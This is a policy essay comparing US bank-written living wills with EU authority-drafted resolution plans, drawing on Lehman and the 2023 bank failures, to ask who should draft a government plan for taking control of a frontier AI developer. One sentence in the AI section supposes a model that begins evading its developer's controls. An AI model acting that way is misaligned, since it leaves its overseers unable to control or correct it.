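# Who should write the plan for taking over an AI developer: lessons from bank living wills and authority-drafted resolution plans

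## What a resolution plan is and why its author matters

A resolution plan sets out in advance how a public authority or a court would deal with the failure of a particular firm. Governments began requiring these plans for large banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In the United States, the banks write the plans and submit them to regulators, while in the European Union a public body writes them using data from the banks. Both arrangements have since been through real bank failures, and their record bears on who should write the plan if a government wanted one for taking control of a company that builds the most capable AI systems.

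### Why bankruptcy suits a large bank badly

When an airline or a steel mill files for bankruptcy, its creditors can no longer sue it or seize its assets. Fortune's *Lehman stress test for bankruptcy laws* (2008) explains that this "automatic stay" gives managers time to reorganise while the company keeps operating. The stay protects a financial firm much less, because it doesn't apply to many of the firm's most important creditors. US law exempts derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an interest rate or some other price, so the firm's trading partners can cancel them and collect at once.

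Banks are also vulnerable because their debts fall due much sooner than they can turn their assets into cash (Merler 2018, *Varieties of Banking Union*). Depositors can ask for their money today, but the loans it funded are repaid over years. A bankruptcy court has to work through motions, claims, a creditors' vote and a confirmation hearing, and depositors will have withdrawn their money long before the vote.

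Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, had 209 registered subsidiaries in twenty-one countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. Fleming and Sarkar found in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* that its retail trading partners cancelled their contracts within weeks, while contracts with large institutions took several years to terminate and longer to settle. Lehman had hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed. Its managers had deliberately avoided planning for bankruptcy because possible partners were still showing interest and because they thought planning would help bring it about. The abruptness of the filing reportedly cost the estate as much as $75 billion, though Fleming and Sarkar also record the view that Lehman lost nothing substantial on its derivatives, which account for $48 billion of that figure.

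It is harder to say how much of the wider panic the bankruptcy caused. Kapur (2015) reports that scholars agree it did immense damage to the financial system but disagree about exactly how responsible Lehman was for the crisis. The Cleveland Fed's *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail* (2011) is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can separate the effect of the filing from that of the uncertainty around it.

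Governments acted before that argument was settled because they had disliked both of their options. In the US, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and has taken over failing banks since the 1930s. But its powers covered only the insured bank, not the holding company above it or an investment bank like Lehman. For those firms, as Merler puts it, the options were a bailout or a disorderly bankruptcy, and the US tried both at great cost.

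### What resolution does instead

Resolution avoids that choice. The *Resolution Q&A* (2019) of the Single Resolution Board, the resolution authority for the euro area's largest banks, defines it as the restructuring of a bank by a resolution authority to protect the public interest. That includes keeping the bank's critical functions going and sparing taxpayers. The authority takes control and can replace the management. It can then sell the business, move the healthy parts into a temporary "bridge bank", put bad assets into a separate vehicle, or "bail in" the bank, which means cancelling shares and turning debt into new shares. Owners bear losses first, then creditors. No creditor should end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency.

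The Single Resolution Board expects most failing banks to go through normal insolvency and reserves resolution for cases where insolvency would harm the public interest.

The main benefit of a plan is speed. Smith (2026), the Bank of England's head of resolution, writes in *Planning to fail* that a modern bank run can leave authorities with only days to act. Once the Board has adopted a scheme for a failing bank, the European Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, have 24 hours to object. But officials can only act that quickly if they already know which company in the group holds the deposits, which contracts must survive and who runs the computers.

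At two summits in 2009, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, committed to ending "too big to fail", the expectation that governments will always rescue the largest banks. Their new coordinating body, the Financial Stability Board, turned that commitment into a standard. *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014) lists twelve features that every country's regime should have. The Board adopted the twelve in October 2011, the G20 endorsed them the next month, and the 2014 edition added guidance without changing them. Several address problems that arose at Lehman. Authorities should be able to step in before a firm's debts exceed its assets, and to temporarily stop trading partners from cancelling contracts, for instance for two business days. The eleventh attribute requires a recovery and resolution plan for every bank of global importance,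 and for any other firm whose failure could upset the financial system.

### Recovery plans, resolution plans and living wills

The phrase "recovery and resolution plan" covers two documents. A recovery plan is the firm's plan for saving itself while its management is still in charge. It might include stopping dividends, raising capital or selling a division. A resolution plan applies if recovery fails. It sets out the functions that must continue, the authority's preferred strategy for preserving them or winding them down, and the obstacles to that strategy.

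The Financial Stability Board's guidance makes the firm's senior management responsible for developing the recovery plan and, where necessary, executing it. The authorities have the same responsibility for the strategies in the resolution plan. Firms must supply the data. The authorities should review the plan with the firm as far as necessary, but may withhold all or part of it. The annexes that set out these roles are guidance and not part of the standard itself, but the standard's eleventh attribute also refers to "the preparation by the resolution authority of resolution plans".

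EU law follows this model. In *Measuring the Implementation of the FSB Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, Coleman, Georgosouli and Rice (2018) compared the EU's bank resolution directive with the Key Attributes item by item and found them largely consistent. The Single Resolution Board drafts the plans for the banks in its charge, and each bank may add an opinion, which becomes part of its plan.

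Under US law, by contrast, the company writes its own plan. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plans* describes this document, commonly called a living will, as setting out the company's strategy for "rapid and orderly resolution" if it fails or comes close to failing. Some writers call every resolution plan a living will, which obscures the difference between these plans and the EU's, which an authority writes. By July 2025, the eight largest US banking groups and 56 foreign ones had to file living wills, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The US approach departs less from the Key Attributes than it appears to, because the FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plans Required*, the 2011 rule that established it, also presents the firms' plans as material for the FDIC's own planning.

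### Four jobs

The question of who writes the plan is easier to answer after separating four jobs: supplying the facts, drafting the plan, judging whether it would work, and carrying it out. One body can do several of these.

| Job | Recovery plan | US living will | EU resolution plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the facts | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| Drafting | The bank | The bank | The resolution authority |
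| Judging | Supervisors | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Largely the same authority, with the bank's opinion attached |
| Carrying out | The bank's managers | The managers under a bankruptcy court, or the FDIC | The Single Resolution Board decides and national authorities act |

Every regime depends on the bank for the facts, but having the authority draft the plan instead of the bank changes how the other jobs fit together. US regulators assess a plan that the bank wrote. The European authority sets out how it would resolve a bank and assesses in the same document whether the bank is resolvable, so it has a stake in its own answer. But it is writing for itself and its national partners, whereas a US bank is writing for people who may ignore its plan. Guidance in the Federal Register allows banks to say publicly that the plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or any other resolution authority.

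### One fact, two drafts

Harbour Bank, an invented example, handles two million payments a day. Its payment software runs on servers that its parent company owns and provides under a services agreement, and the parent employs the engineers who maintain the software. If the bank fails and an authority sells it, the servers stay with the parent, which may be bankrupt too.

Suppose Harbour drafts the plan. It writes, correctly, that payments will continue under an existing agreement, which the parent may not cancel on the grounds that the bank has entered resolution. But it leaves out how useful the agreement would be once the parent has stopped paying its engineers. If Harbour calls the servers an obstacle, regulators may tell it to move the whole system into the bank, at a cost of, say, $80 million.

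Now suppose that the authority writes the plan. Its planner works through headings like those in the Single Resolution Board's *Introduction to Resolution Planning*, which include interdependencies, critical IT systems and operational continuity. She lists the payments system as critical, names the parent as its provider and rates the dependency as high. She adds that the authority can order other companies in the group to keep supplying essential services, a power that the Key Attributes recommend. Her account is also true, and it is franker. But the payments software shares a database with the parent's credit card business, and separating the two would take four months. Her plan omits this because she knows the system from a questionnaire that didn't cover it.

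Harbour's engineers could have told her this in a minute. The Financial Stability Board's guidance on judging resolvability would have brought her closer to the answer. It covers how far a bank has outsourced its payment operations to the rest of its group, and whether the bank keeps a list of key staff and a draft agreement for running payments on a buyer's behalf. The answers to all of those questions could still leave out the database. An official who arrives on a Friday evening with either draft will find no instructions in it for making payments on Monday.

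### Two worries

An authority that writes the plan may not know the firm well enough. The usual evidence for this worry is staff numbers. In IFLR's *PRIMER*, from about 2018, the lawyer Michael Huertas contrasted the FDIC's 6,000 bank examiners with a Single Resolution Board of fewer than 250 people. The comparison is rough, since examiners mostly do other work and the Board can draw on national authorities. More staff would also not solve the deeper problem. The Financial Stability Board tells authorities to identify the information they need and firms to provide it, but an authority can only ask for information it already suspects exists. Much of what matters in a takeover is known only to engineers and traders, who have not written it down, and it changes between annual reviews. An outsider's plan can therefore be thorough and candid but still wrong, and the authority may not discover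 this until it has to use the plan.

A firm that drafts its own plan knows the most about its business but has good reasons to withhold some of what it knows. American Banker's *Why the Living Will Process Sets Banks Up for Failure* points out that regulators who dislike a living will can require the bank to restructure, raise capital, sell businesses or shrink, so banks have a strong incentive to make their plans convincing. A bank can do that without lying, by leaving information out, and Lehman's managers went further by not preparing a plan at all.

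Even an honest firm may write a plan that nobody can execute. Its managers will probably have lost their jobs by the time the plan is used, since EU rules require an authority to replace senior management unless it needs them to stay. The people who carry out the plan will have legal powers that the drafters have never used, and very little time to read. Citigroup's first living will ran to roughly 2,300 pages, and its vice chairman, Michael Helfer, said that others were longer, according to American Banker's *Citi's Helfer Backs FDIC's Resolution Planning*. Helfer defended the exercise as valuable against complaints that it was impractical. He may have been right about what a bank learns from writing such a document, but a stranger might still be unable to use it over a weekend. Of all the plan's readers, the bank has most reason to please the regulator who grades it.

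### From banks to AI developers

A takeover plan, as the term is used here, would set out in advance how a government would take control of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) or of only its most capable systems. No government appears to require one. The idea comes from bank resolution, and one part of it doesn't fit AI developers well.

Banks enter resolution because they are failing, which EU and US law judge by their capital, debts and ability to pay. A government might want control of a solvent AI developer because a model has begun to evade the company's controls, for instance, or because a foreign state is close to stealing the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. Balance sheets don't measure these dangers. The developer's shareholders would still have nearly everything to lose, whereas a failing bank's shareholders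 have often lost most of their money by the time the authority arrives. The developer's managers might also sincerely deny that there was any emergency.

Who writes the plan still matters despite these differences, and some of them make the question more pressing. The developer's staff know where the weights are, who can reach them and what breaks if somebody switches a cluster off. Officials mostly do not, and they lack the decades of routine examinations through which bank supervisors learned their work. The developer also has at least as much reason as a bank to describe itself as well run, if admitting a weakness could lead to an order to change how it works or give officials a reason to take it over.

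A government cannot keep a takeover plan secret from the company that wrote it. This difficulty is minor for banks, but a government that expected an AI developer to resist might want to withhold the plan, as the Financial Stability Board lets authorities do with a firm's resolution plan.

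## The United States: the largest banks write their own plans

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires large banking groups to write living wills. Bankers and regulators call them Title I plans, after the part of the Act that contains the section. In its plan, a group has to show how it could go through an ordinary bankruptcy without seriously harming the US financial system. The FDIC and Federal Reserve set out the details in a joint 2011 rule, which they revised in 2019.

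### What a bank has to write

The company at the top of the group must write the plan. The joint rule of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC covers bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and any US group that regulators class as globally important. It also covers any other financial company that the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, has placed under Federal Reserve supervision. Foreign banks with US operations count their worldwide assets towards the threshold, which is why many of them file.

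The eight largest US banking groups file a plan every two years, and the rest file every three. Larger filers alternate between a full plan and a "targeted" one, which covers capital, liquidity and any questions the regulators set a year in advance. The least complex filers usually send a "reduced" plan that describes only what has changed since the last one.

A full plan starts with the bank's strategy, which describes the steps it would take, how long each would need, and how much cash and capital its important subsidiaries would use up. The bank then matches its businesses to its legal entities, names its main trading partners, and lists the software it uses for risk and accounting, with the legal owner of each system. It also has to map any shared staff, premises or computer systems whose loss would materially affect the group. This requirement would cover the database that the invented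 Harbour Bank shares with its parent's credit card business, but only if Harbour's own staff thought the sharing was material.

The bank must also describe the weaknesses in its own plan and what it has done about them. Regulators can use a thorough description as grounds for a finding against the bank.

Regulators fix some of the plan's assumptions. The banking group has to allow for failing in a severe recession, using economic conditions that the Federal Reserve supplies, and may not count on a government rescue. It also has to plan for resolution under the ordinary Bankruptcy Code. An insured bank can't file for bankruptcy, so in some plans the FDIC takes over the bank while its parent files. The eight largest US groups plan to avoid that split. Only the parent would file, after passing capital and cash down to its subsidiaries, which would stay open. Regulators call this "single point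 of entry".

A bank's board of directors has to approve the plan before the bank submits it, and most of the plan stays confidential. The public section of American Express' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025) is 27 pages long, and much of it describes the company's ordinary business. Outsiders therefore have to judge these plans mainly from what regulators publish about them.

### How the two agencies judge it

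The Federal Reserve and the FDIC normally have 12 months to respond. During the review, the bank must give them whatever information and access to staff they jointly decide they need. They can make two kinds of adverse finding. A deficiency is a weakness that could undermine the feasibility of the plan. A shortcoming is a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility, but that at least one agency does not consider a deficiency. If the bank does not address a shortcoming by its next plan, the agencies may reclassify it as a deficiency.

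Only a deficiency can lead to sanctions, which become more severe in stages:

1. The agencies notify the bank, which normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan and to set out any changes it will make to its business or structure.
2. If the bank misses the deadline or its revision is inadequate, the agencies can raise its capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict its growth, activities or operations.
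3. If the bank still hasn't fixed the problem two years later, the agencies can order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Council and decide that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

Both agencies must agree at every stage, and the process is slow. Suppose Harbour Bank's parent files a plan on 1 July 2027 and the agencies take the full year to find a deficiency. The parent's revision is then due at the end of September 2028. If the agencies reject it and impose restrictions in January 2029, they can't order a sale until January 2031. By then the parent will have filed at least one more plan.

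### Nobody has to follow the plan

A Title I plan does not bind a bankruptcy court, a trustee, the FDIC as receiver or any other authority handling the failed group. The rule also gives creditors and customers no right to sue over the plan.

This is reasonable, because a judge has to hear creditors who had no part in writing the plan, and officials would be foolish to follow a two-year-old strategy that didn't suit the crisis. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board. In a statement on the 2025 plans, Gould (2026) wrote that the failure of one of the largest US banks "will almost certainly not" go according to its plan.

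But the clause also affects what the drafters have to worry about. Regulators can penalise a bank if they find its plan deficient, but a penalty would be of little use after the plan has failed in a crisis, because by then the shareholders have lost most of their money and the senior managers have probably gone.

A plan can also depend heavily on people the drafter doesn't control. American Express proposes to sell the whole group to a single buyer. Its parent company and main operating company would go through bankruptcy court. Meanwhile, the FDIC would take over the bank, move its assets and deposits into a bridge bank, and sell them to the same buyer on a matching timetable. American Express expects the FDIC to cooperate because keeping the card business whole should raise the most money and cost the deposit insurance fund the least.

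That is a sensible argument, and American Express has tried to make cooperation easy by fitting its timetable and sale procedures to the FDIC's, but the FDIC can still do something else. American Express considers large global financial institutions the most likely buyers, and they might be unable to buy anything during a severe recession. The company has prepared alternatives, though it doesn't expect any of them to raise more money.

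If nobody has to follow the plan, most of its value must come from the changes the bank makes while writing it and from what the FDIC learns by reading it.

### The FDIC writes its own plan for a takeover

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act created another way to deal with a failing financial group when bankruptcy would seriously threaten financial stability. The FDIC would take control of the group, and it plans for this itself. In the foreword to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), then-chairman Martin Gruenberg wrote that the agency had been "preparing its own plans" while reviewing the banks' living wills. FDIC staff also meet regularly with foreign authorities to discuss plans for particular firms.

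Two federal bodies, normally the Federal Reserve and the FDIC for a banking group, must recommend a Title II takeover, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it in consultation with the President. Officials call these requirements the "three keys". The Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver if the company's board consents, but must petition a federal court if the board refuses.

The FDIC expects to take over only the parent company. It would move the subsidiaries into a temporary "bridge financial company" and leave behind most claims of shareholders and unsecured creditors to absorb the losses. It would replace the most senior managers, keep other key staff and use the group's own resources to restore the subsidiaries' capital. It could also borrow cash for the bridge company from a special government fund, whereas a bank may not assume extraordinary government support in its living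 will. The process would probably take at least nine months.

In the US, therefore, the plan for each of the two legal routes is written by the party that would lead it. Gould, a critic of the system, defends this division. American Banker's *Gould floats bare-bones resolution planning revamp* reports that he thinks managers belong in the Title I process because they have traditionally prepared the plan that a company in bankruptcy presents to the court. He objects to the bank-written plans that the separate IDI Rule requires, because the FDIC would be the receiver there. FindKnowDo's *OCC Comptroller Criticizes FDIC's Bank Resolution Plans* quotes his argument that by relying on those plans, the FDIC would "outsource the very reason for its existence".

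A government that took control of an AI developer would be acting much more like the FDIC under Title II than like a company in bankruptcy court, and the US government writes the Title II strategy itself. The living will is therefore a weaker precedent for a takeover plan written by the developer than it first appears.

The banks and the FDIC have influenced each other's plans. The largest US banks write their own living wills, but they took the central idea, the single point of entry strategy, from the FDIC, which had developed it for Title II in 2013. The FDIC in turn relies on changes that the banks made during the Title I process, such as simpler structures and better estimates of what each subsidiary would need. No US bank of global importance has yet failed in a way that tested the banks' plans or the FDIC's.

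### What the reviews found

The agencies' reviews of the largest US groups are the best public evidence on how well banks write about their own failure.

| Date of findings | Plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Eleven early filers, US and foreign | The FDIC alone found them not credible |
| April 2016 | The eight largest US groups | Five rejected jointly, two by one agency each, and shortcomings at Citigroup |
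| December 2016 | Revisions from the five rejected groups | Four accepted, restrictions on Wells Fargo |
| December 2017 | The eight largest US groups | Shortcomings at four |
| December 2019 | The eight largest US groups | Shortcomings at six |
| November 2022 | The eight largest US groups | A shortcoming at Citigroup |
| June 2024 | The eight largest US groups | Shortcomings at four, one of which the FDIC considered a deficiency |
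| May 2026 | The eight largest US groups and 56 foreign ones | No shortcomings or deficiencies |
| September 2026 | Fifteen other large groups | No deficiencies, but doubts about American Express |

In 2014 the agencies complained that the banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners, investors and regulators would behave. They also found that the banks had not made, or even identified, the structural changes that an orderly bankruptcy would require. One would expect these faults from a drafter with a reason to look resolvable. The FDIC's board declared the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve only told the banks to improve, so the agencies could not impose sanctions.

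In April 2016 the agencies agreed to reject five banks' plans as not credible. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) lists the five as JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's, so both banks avoided possible sanctions, according to a report in the Lincoln Daily News. Citigroup's was the only plan that neither agency rejected.

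These results are bad for the banks, most of which had been filing plans since 2012, but they also raise a question about how consistently the agencies judged the plans. The two agencies read the same documents under the same law, and each passed a bank that the other had failed. A bank trying in good faith to write a "credible" plan could not have been sure what would satisfy both of them. On the same day, the agencies issued guidance for the 2017 plans, as Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted.

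The five groups submitted revisions that October, and in December the agencies accepted four of them. Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three deficiencies and still had faults in its legal structure and in its arrangements for services that its subsidiaries shared. The agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They also threatened to cap the size of its non-bank business if it didn't submit an adequate revision by the end of March 2017. Wells Fargo satisfied them that April, and they lifted the restrictions.

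Wells Fargo's is the only case in which the agencies have gone beyond asking a bank to resubmit its plan, and they have never ordered a sale. Once penalized, the bank fixed in about four months what it had failed to fix in the previous eight, which suggests that even a mild penalty can work. But the restrictions did little to limit a mainly domestic bank, and the threat of a cap may have done more to persuade it.

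From 2017 the agencies found no joint deficiencies in the eight groups' plans, though they kept finding shortcomings. In 2019, when most of these banks had been writing living wills for seven years, the agencies doubted whether six of the eight could reliably produce, under stress, the data needed to carry out their strategies.

In the 2024 review, the agencies found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to unwind their derivatives, the contracts that had taken years to settle after Lehman's collapse. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it only a shortcoming, so under the joint rule it counted as a shortcoming. Citigroup could therefore wait until its next plan, due in July 2025, to address it. If the agencies had agreed on a deficiency, Citigroup would normally have had 90 days.

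In May 2026 the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the eight groups' 2025 plans, and all four banks had dealt with their derivatives problems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch but Not a Lower Bar* calls this a marked departure, because in every earlier round at least some of the eight had received a shortcoming.

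The banks may have earned the result. Moore & Van Allen describe exercises in which the banks showed that they could speed up asset sales, delay less urgent payments and draw on backup sources of cash. But the firm also links the gentler letters to the administration's deregulation and staff shortages at the agencies. When the agencies cleared the derivatives shortcomings, they cited checks by the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors. If reviewers rely on such checks, a bank that writes its own plan also partly judges it. A clean review is then weaker evidence of the plan's quality than it would be if outsiders had tested everything themselves.

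That September, the agencies expressed doubts about whether American Express's plan was feasible but issued no formal deficiency (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*). They didn't call the problem a shortcoming either, even though it seems to meet the rule's definition of one as a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility.

Gould voted against the letter because he thought it unfair to American Express. According to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026), he objected that the agencies had told the company to address significant concerns without explaining them in detail or saying what would happen if it didn't. He also complained that the changes most likely to protect the company from later sanctions would be costly and inappropriate. Someone who wanted tougher supervision could object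 that the letter was too lenient, because the agencies expressed a serious doubt in a form that carries no formal consequence.

### Did writing the plans change the banks?

The best argument for the American system is that a bank learns about itself by drafting a living will and then fixes the problems it finds. The FDIC credits the Title I process with leading the largest US groups to simplify their legal structures and funding, identify businesses they could sell, and arrange for essential services to continue. It also credits the process with helping them better estimate how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need, and with getting them to set triggers that force managers to act when trouble starts.

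American Express says that since 2017 it has merged its two insured banks, closed a branch in the Cayman Islands and reduced its number of legal entities. It has also rewritten agreements between its companies so that services would continue during a resolution, and prepared a virtual data room where potential buyers could examine the business.

Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the process, and neither shows that drafting plans caused the changes. The agencies narrowed the rule in 2019, exempting American Express from filing for several of those years, until it grew into a higher category in August 2024. The largest banks were also responding to other new rules, such as requirements to issue more long-term debt that could absorb losses and to limit their trading partners' rights to cancel contracts. A bank might well have simplified itself because of those rules, or to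 save money.

The reviews provide better evidence, because in some cases the agencies identified a specific fault and later confirmed that the bank had fixed it. Wells Fargo's legal structure and the four banks' derivatives are the clearest examples. In each case, though, the bank acted after a regulator objected. That supports a system in which banks write the plans and somebody else, with the power to impose penalties, judges them. It is much weaker evidence that drafting by itself improves a bank. An authority that wrote the plan could also order the same repairs.

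An authority might struggle to find the fault in the first place. A bank that has to calculate the cost of unwinding its derivatives will discover whether its systems can produce the numbers, but an official would first have to think of asking.

### What banks and other critics object to

In *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*, Tabitha Edgens writes that some of the plans run to tens of thousands of pages. Edgens works for the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, so she has an interest in lighter requirements. But she argues that the length is a problem for the authorities too, because the FDIC had gathered too much information to use quickly when several banks failed in 2023.

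Gould makes the broader complaint that the process is expensive and driven by procedure, and that it has created work for consultants, lawyers and regulators without making failures much cheaper to handle. In January 2026 he said, "The business of banking does not include planning for one's failure." He worries that banks will organise themselves around a hypothetical collapse instead of around serving customers.

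Lehman's failure weakens Gould's argument. The bank's managers had their own reasons not to plan for bankruptcy, and much of the damage from its collapse fell on other people. A bank left to itself will probably do too little of this planning. Gould is more convincing on how the requirements have grown. He says the agencies first asked for plans, then for the capabilities to carry them out, and then for assurance that those capabilities work. They introduced much of this through guidance and letters to banks, without first inviting public comment, a process he calls "extralegal".

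The plans are also not entirely the banks' own work, because since 2016 the agencies have told banks in increasing detail what to analyse and what to build. Each added instruction gives a bank less freedom to choose subjects that make it look good, but also encourages it to answer only what the regulator asks. The bank then volunteers less of what it knows, which reduces the benefit of having it write the plan.

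Better supervision won't remove the cause of the optimism that the agencies criticised in 2014. Under section 165(d), a bank has to present a plan for an orderly bankruptcy, and the agencies can reject a plan that wouldn't produce one. A bank whose staff concluded that its bankruptcy would be a disaster couldn't just submit that conclusion. It would have to change its business to make an orderly bankruptcy more likely, which is what Congress wanted, or choose assumptions that made one look more likely. The second option is much cheaper, and the regulators have to catch banks that choose it.

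The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have caught flawed plans several times, most plainly in 2016. But in 2014, 2016 and 2024, one agency made a more serious finding than the other would support, and the disagreement worked in the bank's favor. Requiring both agencies to agree protects banks from an arbitrary regulator, which is worthwhile when the final sanction is divestiture. But it also means that the agency that might have to take over the firm can judge its plan a failure without the law treating it as one, as the FDIC did with Citigroup's plan in 2024.

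Banks may soon face lighter requirements. Gould wants them to file only once every five to ten years. In May 2026, FDIC Chairman Travis Hill said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that the FDIC expected to reconsider parts of the Title I process with the Federal Reserve. For now, the eight largest groups must still submit full plans in 2027, and the agencies intend to test more of the groups' capabilities then.

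## The 2023 bank failures and the FDIC's turn away from bank-written strategies

Large insured banks also file plans under the separate IDI Rule, which concerns the bank itself and not the group around it. These plans matter more directly to the FDIC because it would take over the bank. Three banks covered by the rule failed in spring 2023: Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic. Of earlier US bank failures, only Washington Mutual's in 2008 was larger. In 2024 the FDIC responded by asking banks for more strategy and analysis. Under new leadership, it then decided it was asking for too much.

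### What the three banks had filed

The FDIC introduced the requirement in 2012 and suspended it in 2018 while it worked on a new version. In January 2021 it restored the requirement, but only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. These banks could leave out some of the content previously required, and their plans were due between December 2022 and December 2023. SVB and First Republic filed theirs a few months before they failed, according to the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024). When they failed, the FDIC hadn't finished reviewing either plan or given the banks any feedback.

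| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at failure | $209 billion | $110 billion | $229 billion |
| The bank's own plan | Filed, review unfinished | First plan due in June 2023 | Filed, review unfinished |
| Closed | 10 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 | 1 May 2023 |
| The FDIC's final preparation time | One day | Two days | Four days, after seven weeks of close monitoring |
| First step | Temporary bank for insured deposits, then a bridge bank | Bridge bank | Immediate sale |
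| Buyer | First Citizens, after 16 days | Flagstar, after eight days | JPMorgan Chase, the same day |

Gould (2026) says in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* that SVB's failure did not follow its plan. He guessed that neither the bank nor the FDIC had planned for the events of that weekend. On Friday, the FDIC moved SVB's insured deposits into a temporary bank, but not the uninsured ones. On Sunday, the Treasury Secretary invoked the "systemic risk exception", which frees the FDIC from its usual duty to choose the option that costs the deposit insurance fund least. The FDIC then moved all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones, into a bridge bank.

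The FDIC had expected much more warning before a large regional bank failed. Its typical timetable, drawn up before 2023, allowed about nine months on a watch list, six months of heightened monitoring, and a final 90 days to prepare the bridge bank's documents and compare the costs of different options. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) compares this timetable with the actual failures. SVB and Signature never went through heightened monitoring, and the final 90 days shrank to one day for SVB and two for Signature.

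But both banks had been on the watch list since the spring of 2022. Under the FDIC's own framework, staff should use that phase to update planning documents and work through possible scenarios. The speed of the runs explains only part of why the FDIC was not ready.

The failures are a poor test of whether banks write good strategies, because one bank hadn't filed a plan and the FDIC hadn't finished evaluating the other two. They are better evidence that a plan does little good until the people who would use it understand it. In 2024 the FDIC said it had lacked important information for finding buyers for SVB and Signature, even though it had SVB's plan.

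### The FDIC was short of people and tools

The FDIC also wrote plans of its own. According to its Office of Inspector General, FDIC staff drafted three kinds of document for individual banks: an assessment of how resolvable the bank was, a resolution strategy, and a review of whether the bank's critical services could continue. The FDIC kept these alongside the plans that the banks submitted, so before 2023 its framework already provided for both the bank and the FDIC to draft a plan.

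The FDIC didn't have enough staff to do this well. The branch that develops strategies for large banks and handles the banks' own plans had 28 of its 97 positions vacant at the end of February 2023, less than two weeks before SVB failed. Gould, citing the inspector general, attributes weaknesses in the plans partly to this shortage and partly to the suspension that began in 2018.

The FDIC was no better prepared on technology. An internal analysis in 2022 had identified 15 significant gaps, including that the FDIC's procedures for securing a failed bank's computer systems would not scale up to a large bank. When the banks failed in 2023, the FDIC relied on their systems and staff, which made some of the gaps less serious.

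The FDIC's model for comparing bids was also too slow for a weekend sale. The agency has to work out which bid would cost the insurance fund least, and Hill (2025) says in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* that staff often needed days to do this with the old model. Hill says a new model does it in hours.

None of these problems depended on who had drafted the bank's plan. A better strategy from SVB would not have filled the vacancies or made the bidding model faster. But these problems matter to any proposal to have the authority write more of the plan itself, since that would give more work to the branch with the vacancies.

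The FDIC Office of Inspector General made 11 recommendations, and the FDIC agreed to complete them by the end of June 2026. The office still lists one, a training programme for the staff who would carry out a resolution, as unimplemented.

### The 2024 rule asked for more

In June 2024 the FDIC's board approved a new IDI Rule. The lawyer Kate Wellman said it significantly increased what banks had to do (*FDIC final resolution planning rule increases requirements on large insured depository institutions*, 2024). Banks with at least $100 billion in assets had to write a full plan, while those with $50 billion to $100 billion had to file information but not a full strategy.

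A full plan had to cover the whole resolution, from the bank's failure to the end of the process. The bank had to devise a plausible failure scenario, estimate its value under its chosen strategy, and assess how its resolution would affect the wider economy. It also had to identify businesses that the FDIC could sell separately and describe the obstacles to selling them. The FDIC could find the plan not credible and take enforcement action against a bank that broke the rule.

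The FDIC reasoned that the larger a bank is, the fewer buyers can afford it, and that a fast run may leave no time to approach them. It concluded that it couldn't count on selling a large bank over the weekend after it closed, and that it needed a strategy for running the bank in the meantime. The FDIC also argued that its own strategies benefit from a bank's knowledge of itself. Thus the authority that would otherwise draft the plan accepts the main argument for having a firm draft at least part of it.

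### Hill drew the opposite lesson

Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, dissented from the 2024 rule. By April 2025 he was acting chairman and telling bankers that the rule had taken the "wrong lessons" from 2023, as American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards* reported.

Hill's main objection was to the rule's preference for bridge banks. SVB and Signature both lost deposits and value while the FDIC was running them after they failed. Hill compares a bridge bank to a melting ice cube, because customers and staff have little reason to stay with a bank whose future is uncertain. He would rather the FDIC sell the whole bank over the weekend and keep a bridge bank as the fallback.

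He also points to the cost of borrowing. The failures left the FDIC owing the Federal Reserve $273 billion, which it took nearly nine months to repay. The penalty rate alone cost the insurance fund about $1 billion. That figure somewhat overstates the case against bridge banks, because it includes money First Republic borrowed before it failed, and First Republic never went through a bridge bank.

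Hill is probably right that a quick sale is the better outcome. But the FDIC achieved one only at First Republic, which survived for several weeks after the other two banks failed. SVB failed too fast for the FDIC to look for buyers in advance. The FDIC wrote the 2024 rule to prepare for what a fast run might force it to do, while Hill wanted to improve the odds of avoiding that. An authority could reasonably do both, and Hill accepts that the FDIC must be ready to run a bank for a short time. The remaining dispute is whether the bank should be the one to work out the strategy.

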